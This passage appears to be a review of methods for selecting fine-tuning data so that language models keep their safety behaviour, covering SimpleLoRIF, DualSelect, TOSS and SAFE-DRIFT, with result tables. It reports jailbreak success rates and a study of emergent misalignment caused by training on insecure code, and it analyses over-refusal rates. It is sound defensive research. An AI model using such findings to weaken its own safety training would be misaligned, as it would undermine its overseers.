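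Filtering lowered the success rates of ActorBreaker by 3.0 to 6.7 points compared with the full data and by 2.7 to 6.0 points compared with random removal. Some of these differences are not much larger than their errors. Llama 8B resists token strings far better than the smaller models do, but the conversational attack still succeeded against it on 37.7% of the requests after filtering.

### Results on tasks

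The six tests of the models' ability cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following precise instructions (IFEval), school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH 500), short Python programs (MBPP) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused (lower is better).

| Model and data | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH 500 | MBPP | MedQA | Over-refusal |
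|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, full | 19.8 ± 2.5 | 37.2 ± 7.4 | 52.6 ± 8.2 | 26.3 ± 4.3 | 37.8 ± 1.7 | 24.1 ± 2.6 | 65.3 ± 5.8 |
| Qwen 1.7B, random | 21.3 ± 1.2 | 45.2 ± 0.7 | 52.8 ± 1.6 | 31.2 ± 1.2 | 40.4 ± 1.1 | 28.1 ± 0.2 | 69.7 ± 2.1 |
| Qwen 1.7B, SafeTulu | 22.4 ± 0.7 | 46.1 ± 1.4 | 58.1 ± 0.4 | 32.7 ± 0.5 | 40.2 ± 0.8 | 27.1 ± 0.5 | 65.1 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 1B, full | 15.3 ± 0.1 | 43.8 ± 0.7 | 33.4 ± 0.7 | 14.3 ± 0.7 | 24.9 ± 0.4 | 19.3 ± 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.8 |
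| Llama 1B, random | 15.4 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 1.3 | 31.9 ± 0.6 | 15.2 ± 1.2 | 23.7 ± 0.5 | 21.4 ± 1.5 | 61.6 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 1B, SafeTulu | 15.8 ± 0.3 | 43.4 ± 0.5 | 32.6 ± 2.3 | 14.7 ± 1.1 | 25.6 ± 0.8 | 19.8 ± 0.6 | 67.1 ± 1.5 |
| Olmo 1B, full | 14.4 ± 0.4 | 38.0 ± 1.1 | 35.2 ± 0.5 | 9.9 ± 0.5 | 12.7 ± 1.0 | 22.6 ± 0.2 | 49.5 ± 1.5 |
| Olmo 1B, random | 14.3 ± 0.3 | 39.5 ± 0.4 | 36.4 ± 1.3 | 7.7 ± 1.0 | 8.5 ± 4.3 | 22.4 ± 0.5 | 47.7 ± 3.3 |
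| Olmo 1B, SafeTulu | 13.6 ± 0.6 | 38.0 ± 0.2 | 36.7 ± 1.3 | 9.1 ± 0.1 | 12.7 ± 0.6 | 23.0 ± 0.1 | 51.1 ± 1.0 |
| Llama 8B, full | 29.3 ± 1.3 | 66.9 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.5 | 40.0 ± 0.5 | 55.3 ± 0.8 | 45.1 ± 0.3 | 68.6 ± 2.4 |
| Llama 8B, random | 31.1 ± 2.3 | 65.7 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 1.1 | 41.0 ± 1.3 | 55.4 ± 0.5 | 45.6 ± 0.1 | 63.8 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 8B, SafeTulu | 31.6 ± 1.4 | 66.1 ± 1.0 | 67.5 ± 0.4 | 41.7 ± 0.6 | 55.2 ± 0.5 | 45.9 ± 0.5 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |

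Among the models trained on all the data, Qwen's errors are unusually large, which suggests that one of its three runs went badly. Qwen's apparent gains on IFEval and MATH 500 after filtering are therefore doubtful, and removing examples at random produced most of them too. The other models' scores with SafeTulu are nearly all within about a point of their scores with the full data. Olmo lost 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 8B lost 1.0 on GSM8K and 0.8 on IFEval. Of these losses, only the one on GSM8K is clearly larger than its errors, and the margin is small.

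Some of these tests could hardly have revealed a loss. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a score of 14% is not far above guessing, and the two 1B models do no better than guessing on MedQA. Llama 8B provides the best evidence that the filter preserves what the model learns. But even for that model, without scores from before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much training on Tülu 3 improved each skill.

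All of these models over-refuse, rejecting between about half and 70% of the harmless requests. SafeTulu lowered this share for three of the four models compared with the full data, so its lower ASRs do not simply come from refusing everything more often. Compared with random removal, it raised the share for three of the four. The increase for Llama 1B was 5.5 points, much larger than the errors, so part of that model's advantage over the random control may come from refusing more often.

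The anchor score did worse as a filter. Its GCG rates were within three points of those for the full data on every model, and it lowered Llama 1B's GSM8K accuracy from 33.4% to 23.5%. The 23.5% figure has an error of 4.9, so one bad run may explain the drop, and the other three models showed no comparable loss. This version of the anchor score also takes its harmful and safe responses from SafeRLHF, whereas the original uses ten examples from one category. Unlike the anchor score, SimpleLoRIF uses clusters and has no safe anchor, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

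### The content judge and the size of the cut

For the content filter, Qwen 3 8B graded every example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). With six possible grades, many examples tie at the cut-off, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. This probably made most of the judge's selection random. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven unrelated collections of mathematics, code, science and other tasks. That is what would happen if nearly every example in them had the same grade and the random draw took about 15.5% of the examples with that grade. If $f$ is the share of Tülu 3 with a worse grade, then

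$$f + 0.155\,(1 - f) = 0.20,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.05$. On this inference, the judge objected to only about 5% of the data, and almost three quarters of what it removed came from the draw. Reddy and colleagues instead take the even rates as a sign that the judge sees only surface content while gradients pick up something deeper.

The inference also affects how to interpret their test of different removal budgets on Llama 3.2 1B, which produced these GCG rates for both filters.

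| Share removed | Judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 38.0 ± 1.5 |
| 5% | 36.3 ± 1.9 | 35.0 ± 1.5 |
| 10% | 35.0 ± 1.5 | 33.7 ± 1.2 |
| 20% | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 30.3 ± 0.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 ± 2.5 | 39.0 ± 0.6 |

At 5%, where the judge's grades would still determine its choices, the two filters' results are too close to tell apart. SimpleLoRIF does better at 20%, where it can still rank examples that the judge grades as equally harmless. A fairer comparison would use a content score with finer steps, such as the reward model that nearly matched SQSD.

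The judge's results also help explain the rise at 40%, which could come from removing data that supports safety or simply from losing so much data. If most of the judge's choices at 40% were random, its rate of 43.0% roughly approximates the missing random control. SimpleLoRIF's 39.0% would then be somewhat better than random removal of the same size, which favours the loss of data as the explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the judge also removes many safety examples. Under either explanation, a developer can't assume that removing more data makes the model safer. The 20% budget was the best of those tested on this model, but it also worked on the three models outside the sweep.

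### What the filter removed

SimpleLoRIF removed about 40% of the examples in two safety collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The judge removed similar shares, 32.8% and 44.3% respectively. In WildJailbreak, for example, SimpleLoRIF removed a one-sentence refusal of a request about illegal pornography, but kept a response that declines to help with a dogfight and offers to talk about legal activities with dogs. The published rates don't show how many of the removed examples were refusals and how many were helpful answers.

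Training on a refusal should make unsafe responses less likely, so it is odd for one to score as harmful. The formula for compressed gradients suggests a possible reason, though nobody has tested it. The factor $v \cdot v'$ compares the two examples' inputs to a layer, and will tend to be large when both are about the same harmful subject. The other factor, $u \cdot u'$, compares the changes that the two examples would cause, and determines the sign. A shared subject would therefore push safety examples towards either end of the ranking, and small errors in the compressed $u$ could determine which. Taking the best match among many clusters would make this worse, since a refusal would need to resemble only one of them to score as harmful.

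A score based only on unsafe responses has no safe anchor to subtract what refusals and harmful answers have in common. But the anchor score performed worse here, so adding a safe anchor may not be enough. A simple test would be to keep the safety collections intact and remove the same number of examples from the rest of Tülu 3. This would be fairly easy to set up with the tool Reddy and colleagues released, which can filter only chosen collections. If the ASR fell further, removing refusals would have been a mistake that the other removals outweighed.

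Outside the safety data, the removed examples share some patterns. In NuminaMath, which contains mathematics solutions that run Python code, examples with an error message from a failed run were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among those kept. In other datasets, the filter tended to remove arithmetic word problems and simple programming requests, and it kept more of the problems that involve setting up equations. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations, it removed an exchange in which the user says "hi" and the assistant offers help. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that the patterns are only correlations.

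CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, is one exception to this pattern. There, the filter was more likely to remove general discussion of software architecture and slightly less likely to remove answers with runnable code, which is hard to explain if directness is the main cause.

Gradient length could explain several of the patterns instead. The printed formula for the score does not divide by the length of the sample's gradient, although the paper mentions such a division when describing the clustering. If the final ranking used the undivided score, samples with a high loss would tend to rank high. Error messages are hard to predict, whereas long repeating decimals are very easy. The filter removed examples with such decimals at only 0.36 times the usual rate. Removed examples were also at least 20% shorter than kept ones in six of the eleven main collections, and short responses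 tend to have long gradients. This too is an inference, but a developer could check it by comparing the filter's ranking with a ranking by gradient length alone.

### The check on insecure code

Before filtering Tülu 3, Reddy and colleagues tested the score on emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that training on insecure code can cause. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both already fine-tuned on insecure code. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the answers that Claude judged clearly misaligned. They then used these answers as the reference for scoring the insecure and secure code samples.

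After the insecure-code training, the AUC for telling insecure from secure code was high for Mistral (0.865) but low for Qwen (0.604). Before that training, it was close to chance for both models, at 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen.

The experiment is confounded because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure samples but not on the secure ones. The scores may therefore partly separate familiar code from unfamiliar code. Repeating the comparison in a model trained on the secure samples would help rule this out.

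Swapping the harmful answers between the two fine-tuned models gave mixed results. Mistral's gradients still separated secure from insecure code when the harmful answers came from Qwen, with an AUC of 0.832. With Mistral's answers and Qwen's gradients, the AUC was 0.247. Reddy and colleagues read this as a failure to transfer, but a score with no information would give an AUC of about 0.5. Instead, the ranking was reversed, and secure code looked more harmful than insecure code about three times out of four.

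The AUC also varied with model size. Among Qwen coding models without the insecure-code training, it rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The smallest model did no better than chance, yet SafeTulu uses a scoring model of about that size. The results on Tülu 3 somewhat support Reddy and colleagues' view that ordinary safety damage is more direct and so easier to detect, but they also mean that the insecure-code test is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

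Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only general safety, not specific harms or behaviours such as flattering the user, and that SafeRLHF was their only target set. The choice of target could matter a good deal, because the anchor score flagged different kinds of harmless samples when its harm category changed.

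## DualSelect: choosing safety references and task samples together

SimpleLoRIF and the other filters described so far choose their safety references before training and never change them. Chen and colleagues argue that different training data puts different safety behaviour at risk. For example, training on mathematics may weaken refusals of one kind of harmful request, and training on code another. A fixed reference set will then include many examples of behaviour that is not at risk and may miss some behaviour that is. Their method, DualSelect, selects the references as well as the task samples. It also trains the model a little on the chosen references, which makes it harder to tell how much the filtering contributes.

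### Whether different tasks endanger different refusals

To test their objection, Chen and colleagues briefly trained a model on task data alone. For each of several batches of task samples, they then selected safety references from the training part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, choosing those that had a high loss and conflicted with the batch's gradient. The overlap between two selections, meaning the number of references in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.19, compared with 0.010 for random selections.

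An overlap of 0.19 means that two selections of equal size share about a third of their references. The other two thirds may differ for reasons unrelated to the task, because batch gradients are noisy and even two batches of similar mathematics problems would select somewhat different references. Some overlap is also expected, because a reference's loss is the same for every batch, so batches repeatedly select those with a very high loss. Grouping the batches into reasoning, coding, writing, question answering and mathematics gives better evidence that the task affects selection. Chen and colleagues report that these groups select references from different categories of harm.

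They also tested whether the choice of references matters during training. Starting from the same briefly trained model, they trained for 50 steps with each way of choosing references. They then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities on 1,024 separate safety prompts had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Compared with training on the task alone, DualSelect's references reduced the median divergence by 0.046 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and a fixed set of the same size reduced it by 0.025. But a model can stay closer to the original without refusing more harmful requests, and 50 steps is a short run.

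Some independent evidence suggests that the same safety examples protect better on some tasks than on others. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks, with and without one random safety example from the Aegis dataset for every 100 task samples. The safety examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 16.47% to 1.75% when the task was WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions, but only from 28.48% to 21.75% when it was programming. When the same mixture was used with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the ASR fell from 20.67% to 3.19% for programming and rose from 17.51% to 27.07% for medical questions. The value of a safety example therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

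DataRx selects examples based on what the model lacks, without considering the task. It uses activations to compare the model's own response to each harmful request with the reference refusal, and keeps the examples where the two differ most. With Aegis, Llama3's average ASR was 4.31%, compared with 7.50% for random selection. ASR was close to 1% on five of the seven tasks, but 15.00% after fine-tuning on programming and 10.58% after translation. Considering the task might help with those two.

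### How DualSelect chooses

DualSelect gives each task sample a weight $w_i$ and each safety reference a weight $p_j$, with each set of weights adding up to one. Leaving out the terms that keep the weights spread out, its objective amounts to

$$\min_w \max_p \; \sum_i w_i L_i + \lambda \sum_j p_j L^{\text{ref}}_j - \mu \cos\big(g_{\text{task}}(w),\, g_{\text{ref}}(p)\big),$$

where $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the weighted average gradients of the samples and the references. The maximum over $p$ finds the worst case for safety, the references that the model handles badly and that the task threatens. The minimum over $w$ then finds task samples that are easy to learn and do little damage in that worst case.

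Solving for both sets of weights at once would take too much computation, so DualSelect fixes one side while it scores the other. A short warm-up on task data gives the first task direction. DualSelect then scores each reference by

$$a_j = L^{\text{ref}}_j - \frac{\mu}{\lambda} \cos(g^{\text{ref}}_j, g_{\text{task}})$$

and keeps the highest scores. Keeping 10% of the reference pool worked best. The average gradient of the selected references becomes the new $g_{\text{ref}}$, and DualSelect repeats the selection each epoch.

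Suppose $\mu/\lambda$ is 1. A refusal about weapons with a loss of 0.8 and a cosine of +0.1 scores 0.7, while a refusal about self-harm with a loss of 0.5 and a cosine of −0.4 scores 0.9. DualSelect prefers the refusal about self-harm because the task conflicts with it, even though the model's loss on it is lower. This makes opposite effects less likely to cancel in an average, because a task sample that weakens refusals about self-harm will conflict with a reference direction based mainly on self-harm.

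DataRx provides some support for including the loss in the reference score. Zhang and colleagues compared training on safety requests the model already refused with training on requests it answered unsafely, using the same one-sentence refusal as the response to every request. In all three models tested, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to a lower ASR.

With the references fixed, DualSelect scores each task sample by $b_i$, its loss minus $\mu$ times its cosine with $g_{\text{ref}}$. It then keeps samples, starting from the lowest score, until they hold at least 90% of the batch's target tokens. This penalises difficult samples and can remove data even when nothing conflicts. From a batch of 64 equally long samples, DualSelect would drop six, whether none or 30 of them conflicted. From a batch of eight, it would drop none, because seven samples hold only 87.5%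 of the tokens.

A variant needs no safe responses. It uses the gradient of the divergence between the current model's predictions on safety prompts and the original model's. This gradient is zero at the start of training because the two models are identical, so the variant can't score anything until after the warm-up.

### Adding a safety gradient to the update

After selecting the samples, DualSelect changes the update itself to

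$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{ref}},$$

where $g_{\text{task}}$ now comes from the retained samples. The second term has the same effect as adding the chosen safe responses to the training data with weight $\rho$, except that DualSelect reuses the same $g_{\text{ref}}$ until it next selects references.

This corrected update no longer conflicts with the references if its inner product with $g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero or positive, which requires

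$$\rho \ge -\cos(g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{ref}})\, \frac{\lVert g_{\text{task}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine of −0.3, $\rho$ must be at least 0.3 to remove the conflict completely. The best setting Chen and colleagues found was 0.20, which would remove two thirds of the conflict in this example.

The table shows safety and task scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with different values of $\rho$. Both scores are win rates against a model with ordinary fine-tuning, so 50 means no improvement over that model.

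| $\rho$ | Safety | Task | Average cosine before correction | Steps without conflict after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.36 | 65.04 | −0.031 | 59.1% |
| 0.10 | 85.63 | 64.96 | 0.006 | 66.7% |
| 0.20 | 87.98 | 64.92 | 0.019 | 72.4% |
| 0.40 | 87.54 | 64.58 | 0.016 | 75.3% |
| 0.80 | 86.49 | 63.72 | 0.011 | 78.7% |

The reference gradient is probably often much shorter than the task gradient, perhaps because the gradients of different references partly cancel. Without the correction, the average cosine between the two was only slightly negative, even though DualSelect chooses references that conflict with the task. If the gradients had equal lengths, a small $\rho$ would usually be enough to remove the conflict, and the 21.3% of steps that still conflicted at $\rho = 0.80$ would need cosines below −0.8, which seems implausible.

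Above 0.20, conflict kept getting rarer, but safety got slightly worse. So agreement with the chosen references is an imperfect guide to safety on other requests.

### The comparison with other methods

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on two datasets. REDORCA, created for the experiments in *SEAL*, combines 90,000 general instructions and answers with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming. About a fifth of its samples are therefore suspect, so it largely tests whether a method can cope with harmful content. GSM8K contains only school mathematics and is closer to a test on harmless data.

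For the safety scores, GPT-5.3 Chat compared each model's responses with those of the same model after standard fine-tuning on all the data. This baseline scores 50 by definition. The prompts came from the HH test set and from HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' benchmark of harmful requests.

The rivals included SEAL, which learns weights for selecting samples, and TOSS, which removes single tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, designed TOSS because one answer can contain both useful and harmful material. They train one copy of the model on harmful data and another on useful data, then give each token the score

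$$\text{score} = \log p_{\text{harmful}}(\text{token}) - \log p_{\text{useful}}(\text{token}).$$

TOSS excludes the highest-scoring 10% of tokens from the training loss but keeps the rest of each answer. Ignoring the first five tokens of every response also improved safety, but it made the model worse at the task.

The table gives the average of the two safety win rates. All the selection methods kept the same number of target tokens, so random removal is a proper control.

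| Method | REDORCA, Gemma | REDORCA, Qwen | REDORCA, Llama | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Random removal | 55.76 | 57.06 | 56.59 | 53.52 | 56.75 | 54.35 |
| SafeInstr | 57.76 | 57.94 | 56.60 | 57.92 | 62.44 | 59.60 |
| SEAL | 63.83 | 65.14 | 64.04 | 58.69 | 62.93 | 65.22 |
| LARF | 66.61 | 68.00 | 67.29 | 60.53 | 64.72 | 64.94 |
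| TOSS | 77.30 | 82.38 | 82.10 | 71.12 | 76.21 | 78.55 |
| SQSD | 78.45 | 82.40 | 82.18 | 71.97 | 77.31 | 76.67 |
| DualSelect | 83.55 | 87.72 | 87.98 | 78.20 | 86.24 | 81.85 |

DualSelect has the best average in every column, by 3.3 to 8.9 points. On REDORCA, its lead comes entirely from the HH test. On HEx-PHI, SQSD was slightly better for Gemma, as was TOSS for Qwen and Llama. If the main experiments drew their references from the same pool as the diagnostic tests, DualSelect trained on safe responses from the collection that also supplied the HH test. The prompts were different, but the model may still have learnt a style of answer that does well on that test. This can't explain the whole advantage, because DualSelect led on both tests after training on GSM8K.

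The scores for TOSS are also lower than its developers reported. On REDORCA with Llama-3-8B, Li, Liu and colleagues report 88.82 on HH and 87.54 on HEx-PHI, an average of 88.2, compared with 82.1 in the table. Chen and colleagues did not include the improved version, TOSS-Pro, which averaged 91.3. The scores are not directly comparable because the judges (GPT-4o in the TOSS paper) and the models used for comparison were different. But SEAL averaged between 63.5 and 64.8 on the same tests in all three teams' experiments, which makes the change of judge a less convincing explanation for the gap in TOSS.

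The reported errors are also surprisingly small, at most 0.34 points for any single safety test. On the 330 requests in the original HEx-PHI, changing one verdict from a loss to a win moves the win rate by 0.3 points. If the errors come from repeated training runs, their results must have been almost identical, but Reddy and colleagues found errors of up to several points between runs.

### Task performance

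On GSM8K, DualSelect kept accuracy at or slightly above the level of standard fine-tuning.

| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 38.37% | 87.95% | 79.73% |
| Random removal | 37.52% | 86.84% | 78.88% |
| SafeInstr | 38.10% | 87.21% | 79.42% |
| SEAL | 38.45% | 87.38% | 79.68% |
| LARF | 38.62% | 87.46% | 79.84% |
| TOSS | 38.91% | 87.74% | 80.24% |
| SQSD | 39.18% | 88.03% | 80.06% |
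| DualSelect | 39.34% | 88.12% | 80.18% |

Removing the same amount of data at random lowered accuracy by about one point, so DualSelect did better than random selection. It beat standard fine-tuning by 0.17 to 0.97 points, and even the largest gain is only about 13 more correct answers on the 1,319 test problems. The comparison does not include the models before fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much fine-tuning improved their accuracy.

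The results also provide missing evidence on how SQSD affects task accuracy. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* trained separate models on groups of samples and measured only their safety. The DualSelect experiments used SQSD as an ordinary filter, and accuracy did not fall for any of the three models.

On REDORCA, every filter except random removal considerably improved the judged quality of ordinary answers. DualSelect's win rate was between 64 and 65 for all three models. These filters probably removed many of the red-teaming dialogues, which differ in style from the instructions in the task test, so the improvement may not carry over to datasets without such a mixture.

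### How much the filter contributes

Chen and colleagues removed one part of DualSelect at a time, using Llama-3-8B and REDORCA.

| Version | Safety | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.98 | 64.92 |
| Without task compatibility | 83.68 | 64.28 |
| Without final correction | 82.36 | 65.04 |
| Without task scoring | 81.41 | 63.47 |
| Without reference selection | 79.60 | 64.17 |

Without the final correction, DualSelect only filters the data, and its safety score (82.36) is nearly the same as those of the best competing methods, SQSD (82.18) and TOSS (82.10). Random removal scores only 56.59, so the filter works, but DualSelect's advantage over SQSD and TOSS comes from also training on safety references.

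Without task scoring, DualSelect still uses the selected references to correct the update but does not rank the task samples. This version scored 81.41, which means the correction can achieve nearly as much as the filter. Combining the two raises the score to about 88, so their effects overlap heavily. A developer who already had good safety references could probably get most of this benefit without scoring task samples.

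Removing only task compatibility, the cosine in the sample score, worsened the result by 4.30 points, while removing the whole sample score worsened it by 6.57. If the version without compatibility still ranks samples by loss, about a third of the benefit of scoring came from avoiding high-loss samples. On REDORCA, ranking by loss may simply be another way to find unusual or unsafe dialogues.

The choice of references made the largest difference. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept DualSelect's task samples and changed only the references. Random references gave a safety score of 80.83, references with the highest loss gave 82.94, and a fixed set with high loss and high average conflict gave 84.48. DualSelect's references gave 87.98.

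Correcting the update with random references was therefore worse than not correcting it, which scored 82.36. This seems odd, since the references are safe responses, but Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect of the same kind. Adding 1% of random examples from the BeaverTails dataset raised Llama3's average ASR from 20.24% to 59.23%, which they attribute to noisy or low-quality examples. DualSelect also did better than an adapted version of SPF, which corrects the update without choosing references for each task. The adapted version scored 80.30 on the same task samples, also below no correction, so it may not have been a strong test of SPF.

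Selecting the references more often did not help. The score was 87.92, and training time rose from 1.34 to 1.82 times that of standard fine-tuning. If each batch endangers different refusals, more frequent selection should have improved safety. DualSelect may do better than a fixed set mainly because its references are updated as the model changes, and less because they match particular tasks.

These tests all used REDORCA, in which about a fifth of the samples are potentially unsafe. They can't show how much the filter contributes on GSM8K, where every sample is harmless and the improvement could come mostly from the correction.

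### Harmful answers and over-refusal

Because win rates are only relative, it helps that Chen and colleagues also measured ASR and over-refusal directly for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | REDORCA, ASR | REDORCA, over-refusal | GSM8K, ASR | GSM8K, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 52.8% | 4.7% | 38.4% | 4.3% |
| Random removal | 49.6% | 5.1% | 36.9% | 4.6% |
| SafeInstr | 47.2% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 7.2% |
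| SEAL | 39.1% | 6.8% | 28.6% | 6.3% |
| LARF | 35.6% | 6.2% | 29.1% | 5.8% |
| TOSS | 21.9% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| SQSD | 20.6% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 6.8% |
| DualSelect | 15.8% | 5.8% | 14.6% | 5.1% |

DualSelect reduced ASR the most and raised over-refusal by only 1.1 points on REDORCA, to 5.8%. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which a model has little reason to refuse. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous would be a harder test, and Zhang and colleagues found that safer models generally refused more of them.

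On GSM8K, SQSD and TOSS roughly halved the ASR by removing about a tenth of the target tokens. If these results hold up, a small part of a harmless dataset causes much of the damage to safety.

Adding safety examples may also be a stronger alternative than the SafeInstr results suggest. In the DataRx experiments, fine-tuning Llama3-8B on GSM8K gave an ASR of 30.96%. Adding 1% of random Aegis examples lowered it to 5.37%, and choosing them with DataRx lowered it to 0.91%. Accuracy was about 66% in all three cases. The learning rate was 20 times the one Chen and colleagues used for Llama, and the safety tests were different, so these figures don't show that DataRx is better. But they are a good reason to test DualSelect against carefully chosen refusals.

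### Reliance on judges and computing cost

All the safety scores depend on automatic judges. Chen and colleagues repeated the REDORCA comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and DualSelect still had the highest average safety score for every model, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge. However, the judges scored the same responses with the same instructions, and Chen and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

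In one published example, a user asks where to find the dark web. The model trained with TOSS produces a stray sentence and then a brief refusal, while the one trained with DualSelect refuses and offers to discuss online safety instead. A judge could prefer the second response even though both models refused. Chen and colleagues present this refusal as the safer behaviour, but the question also has legitimate answers, and some users would reasonably find the refusal excessive.

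DualSelect needs 1.34 times the GPU time of standard fine-tuning. The final training takes 0.90 times as long because there is less data, and scoring adds 0.44. By the same measure, LARF takes 1.05 times as long as standard fine-tuning, TOSS 1.72, SQSD 1.86 and SEAL 2.05. DualSelect raises peak memory from 39.8 to 40.6 gigabytes per GPU. Its time advantage over SEAL and SQSD would shrink for a developer who fine-tunes repeatedly on the same data, because SEAL's trained selector and SQSD's directions can be reused, while DualSelect scores the samples again during each run.

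## Selecting for task gain while limiting harm to safety

DualSelect favours task samples with a low loss, which are easy to learn but not necessarily useful. Most of the other filters score only the effect on safety, so they give the same rank to two samples that conflict with safety equally, even if only one helps the model learn the task. For example, if the first entry of a gradient is again its inner product with safety and the second is its contribution to the task, samples with gradients $(-0.5, 2)$ and $(-0.5, 0)$ get the same rank, although a developer would much rather remove the second.

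This mistake often matters little when a filter removes 10% of the data. It matters more when a developer keeps only a small part of a large, mixed pool, because the selection then also determines how much the model learns.

### A limit on how far behaviour may change

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, look for the samples that improve a task most within a fixed allowance for side effects. The developer supplies a large pool of candidate samples, a small target set that shows the skill to improve, and a reference set of prompts on which the model should behave as before. Drift is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's outputs on the reference prompts. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$,

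$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ comes from the gradients of the model's own responses to the reference prompts. It is large in directions where a small step changes those responses a lot.

Drift starts at zero and can only rise, so the formula has no first-order term. Drift therefore doesn't show the direction of a change, and making the model refuse more harmful requests can count as much as making it refuse fewer. Springer and colleagues assume this symmetry.

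With $g$ as the average gradient on the target set, the ideal update solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta \le D_{\max}, \quad \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The first limit caps the drift, and the second keeps the step short enough for the approximations to hold. When both limits matter, the solution points along

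$$-(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the two limits determine the number $\alpha$. The inverse shrinks the update in the sensitive directions. A looser drift limit means a larger $\alpha$, and the update turns back towards $-g$, the direction that LESS follows.

In one of their invented examples, the best direction for the task is $(1, 1)$, and a step along the first axis causes 25 times as much drift as an equal step along the second. A step of length 1 in the task direction gives a gain of 1.41 and a drift of 6.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the step turns to about $(0.08, 1.00)$, which reduces the gain by 24% to 1.07 and the drift by 91% to 0.57. If the task depended only on the first axis, the only way to reduce drift would be to learn less.

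In theory, under a drift limit of $D_{\max}$, the probability of any set of unwanted responses, averaged over the reference prompts, can rise by at most about $\sqrt{D_{\max}/2}$. A limit of 0.00001 allows a rise of 0.2 percentage points, a limit of 0.01 allows 7 points, and a limit of 1 allows 71. Jung and colleagues used 0.00001 in their coding experiment but 1 in their medical one, where the bound rules out very little. The bound also applies only to the ideal update, not to the training that follows, so they choose the limit by testing several values on validation data.

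### From the ideal update to a set of samples

Even with LoRA, a 7B model has millions of trainable parameters, too many to estimate $F$ reliably from a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. SAFE-DRIFT therefore works with a small set of directions. It first finds the directions in which the reference gradients are strongest. It then subtracts the components along these directions from the target and candidate gradients and finds the strongest directions in what remains. The coding experiment used 512 directions from the first step and 128 from the second, and the medical experiment used 64 and 16.

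The second group is necessary because a task may have little to do with the reference set. Its gradients would then be nearly zero when projected onto the reference directions, so all candidates would look equally useless. The approximation treats the second group as free of drift, which is not quite true. It can also miss directions specific to the target skill, because the candidates usually far outnumber the target examples.

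The last step is to find $S$ samples whose average training step comes close to the ideal update. Let $d_i$ be sample $i$'s share of that average step and $d^{*}$ the ideal update, both rescaled so that sensitive directions count for more. Each sample gets the score

$$s_i = \langle d_i, d^{*} \rangle - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert d_i \rVert^2.$$

The rescaling cancels out of the first term, which rewards agreement with the target gradient. The second term penalises large steps, especially in sensitive directions. SAFE-DRIFT shortlists the highest-scoring samples and then selects from them one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the running total closest to $d^{*}$. It can therefore choose samples whose side effects cancel, which a filter that scores each sample separately could do only by chance.

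In large selections, the running total probably affects which samples are picked more than each sample's own penalty does. Each sample contributes only $1/S$ of the average step, so its reward scales as $1/S$ and its own penalty as $1/S^2$. The procedure has to pick exactly $S$ samples, even if the last ones make the match worse, and the result can exceed the drift limit.

### What a tighter limit costs

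Jung and colleagues tested four combinations of task and reference set on OLMo-2-7B models. The reference sets were tests of stereotyped completions (StereoSet), social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU). None of them measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Within each experiment, every method selected the same share of the pool, between 5% and 25%. For the stereotype score, a change close to zero is best.

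| Experiment | Measure | Random | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
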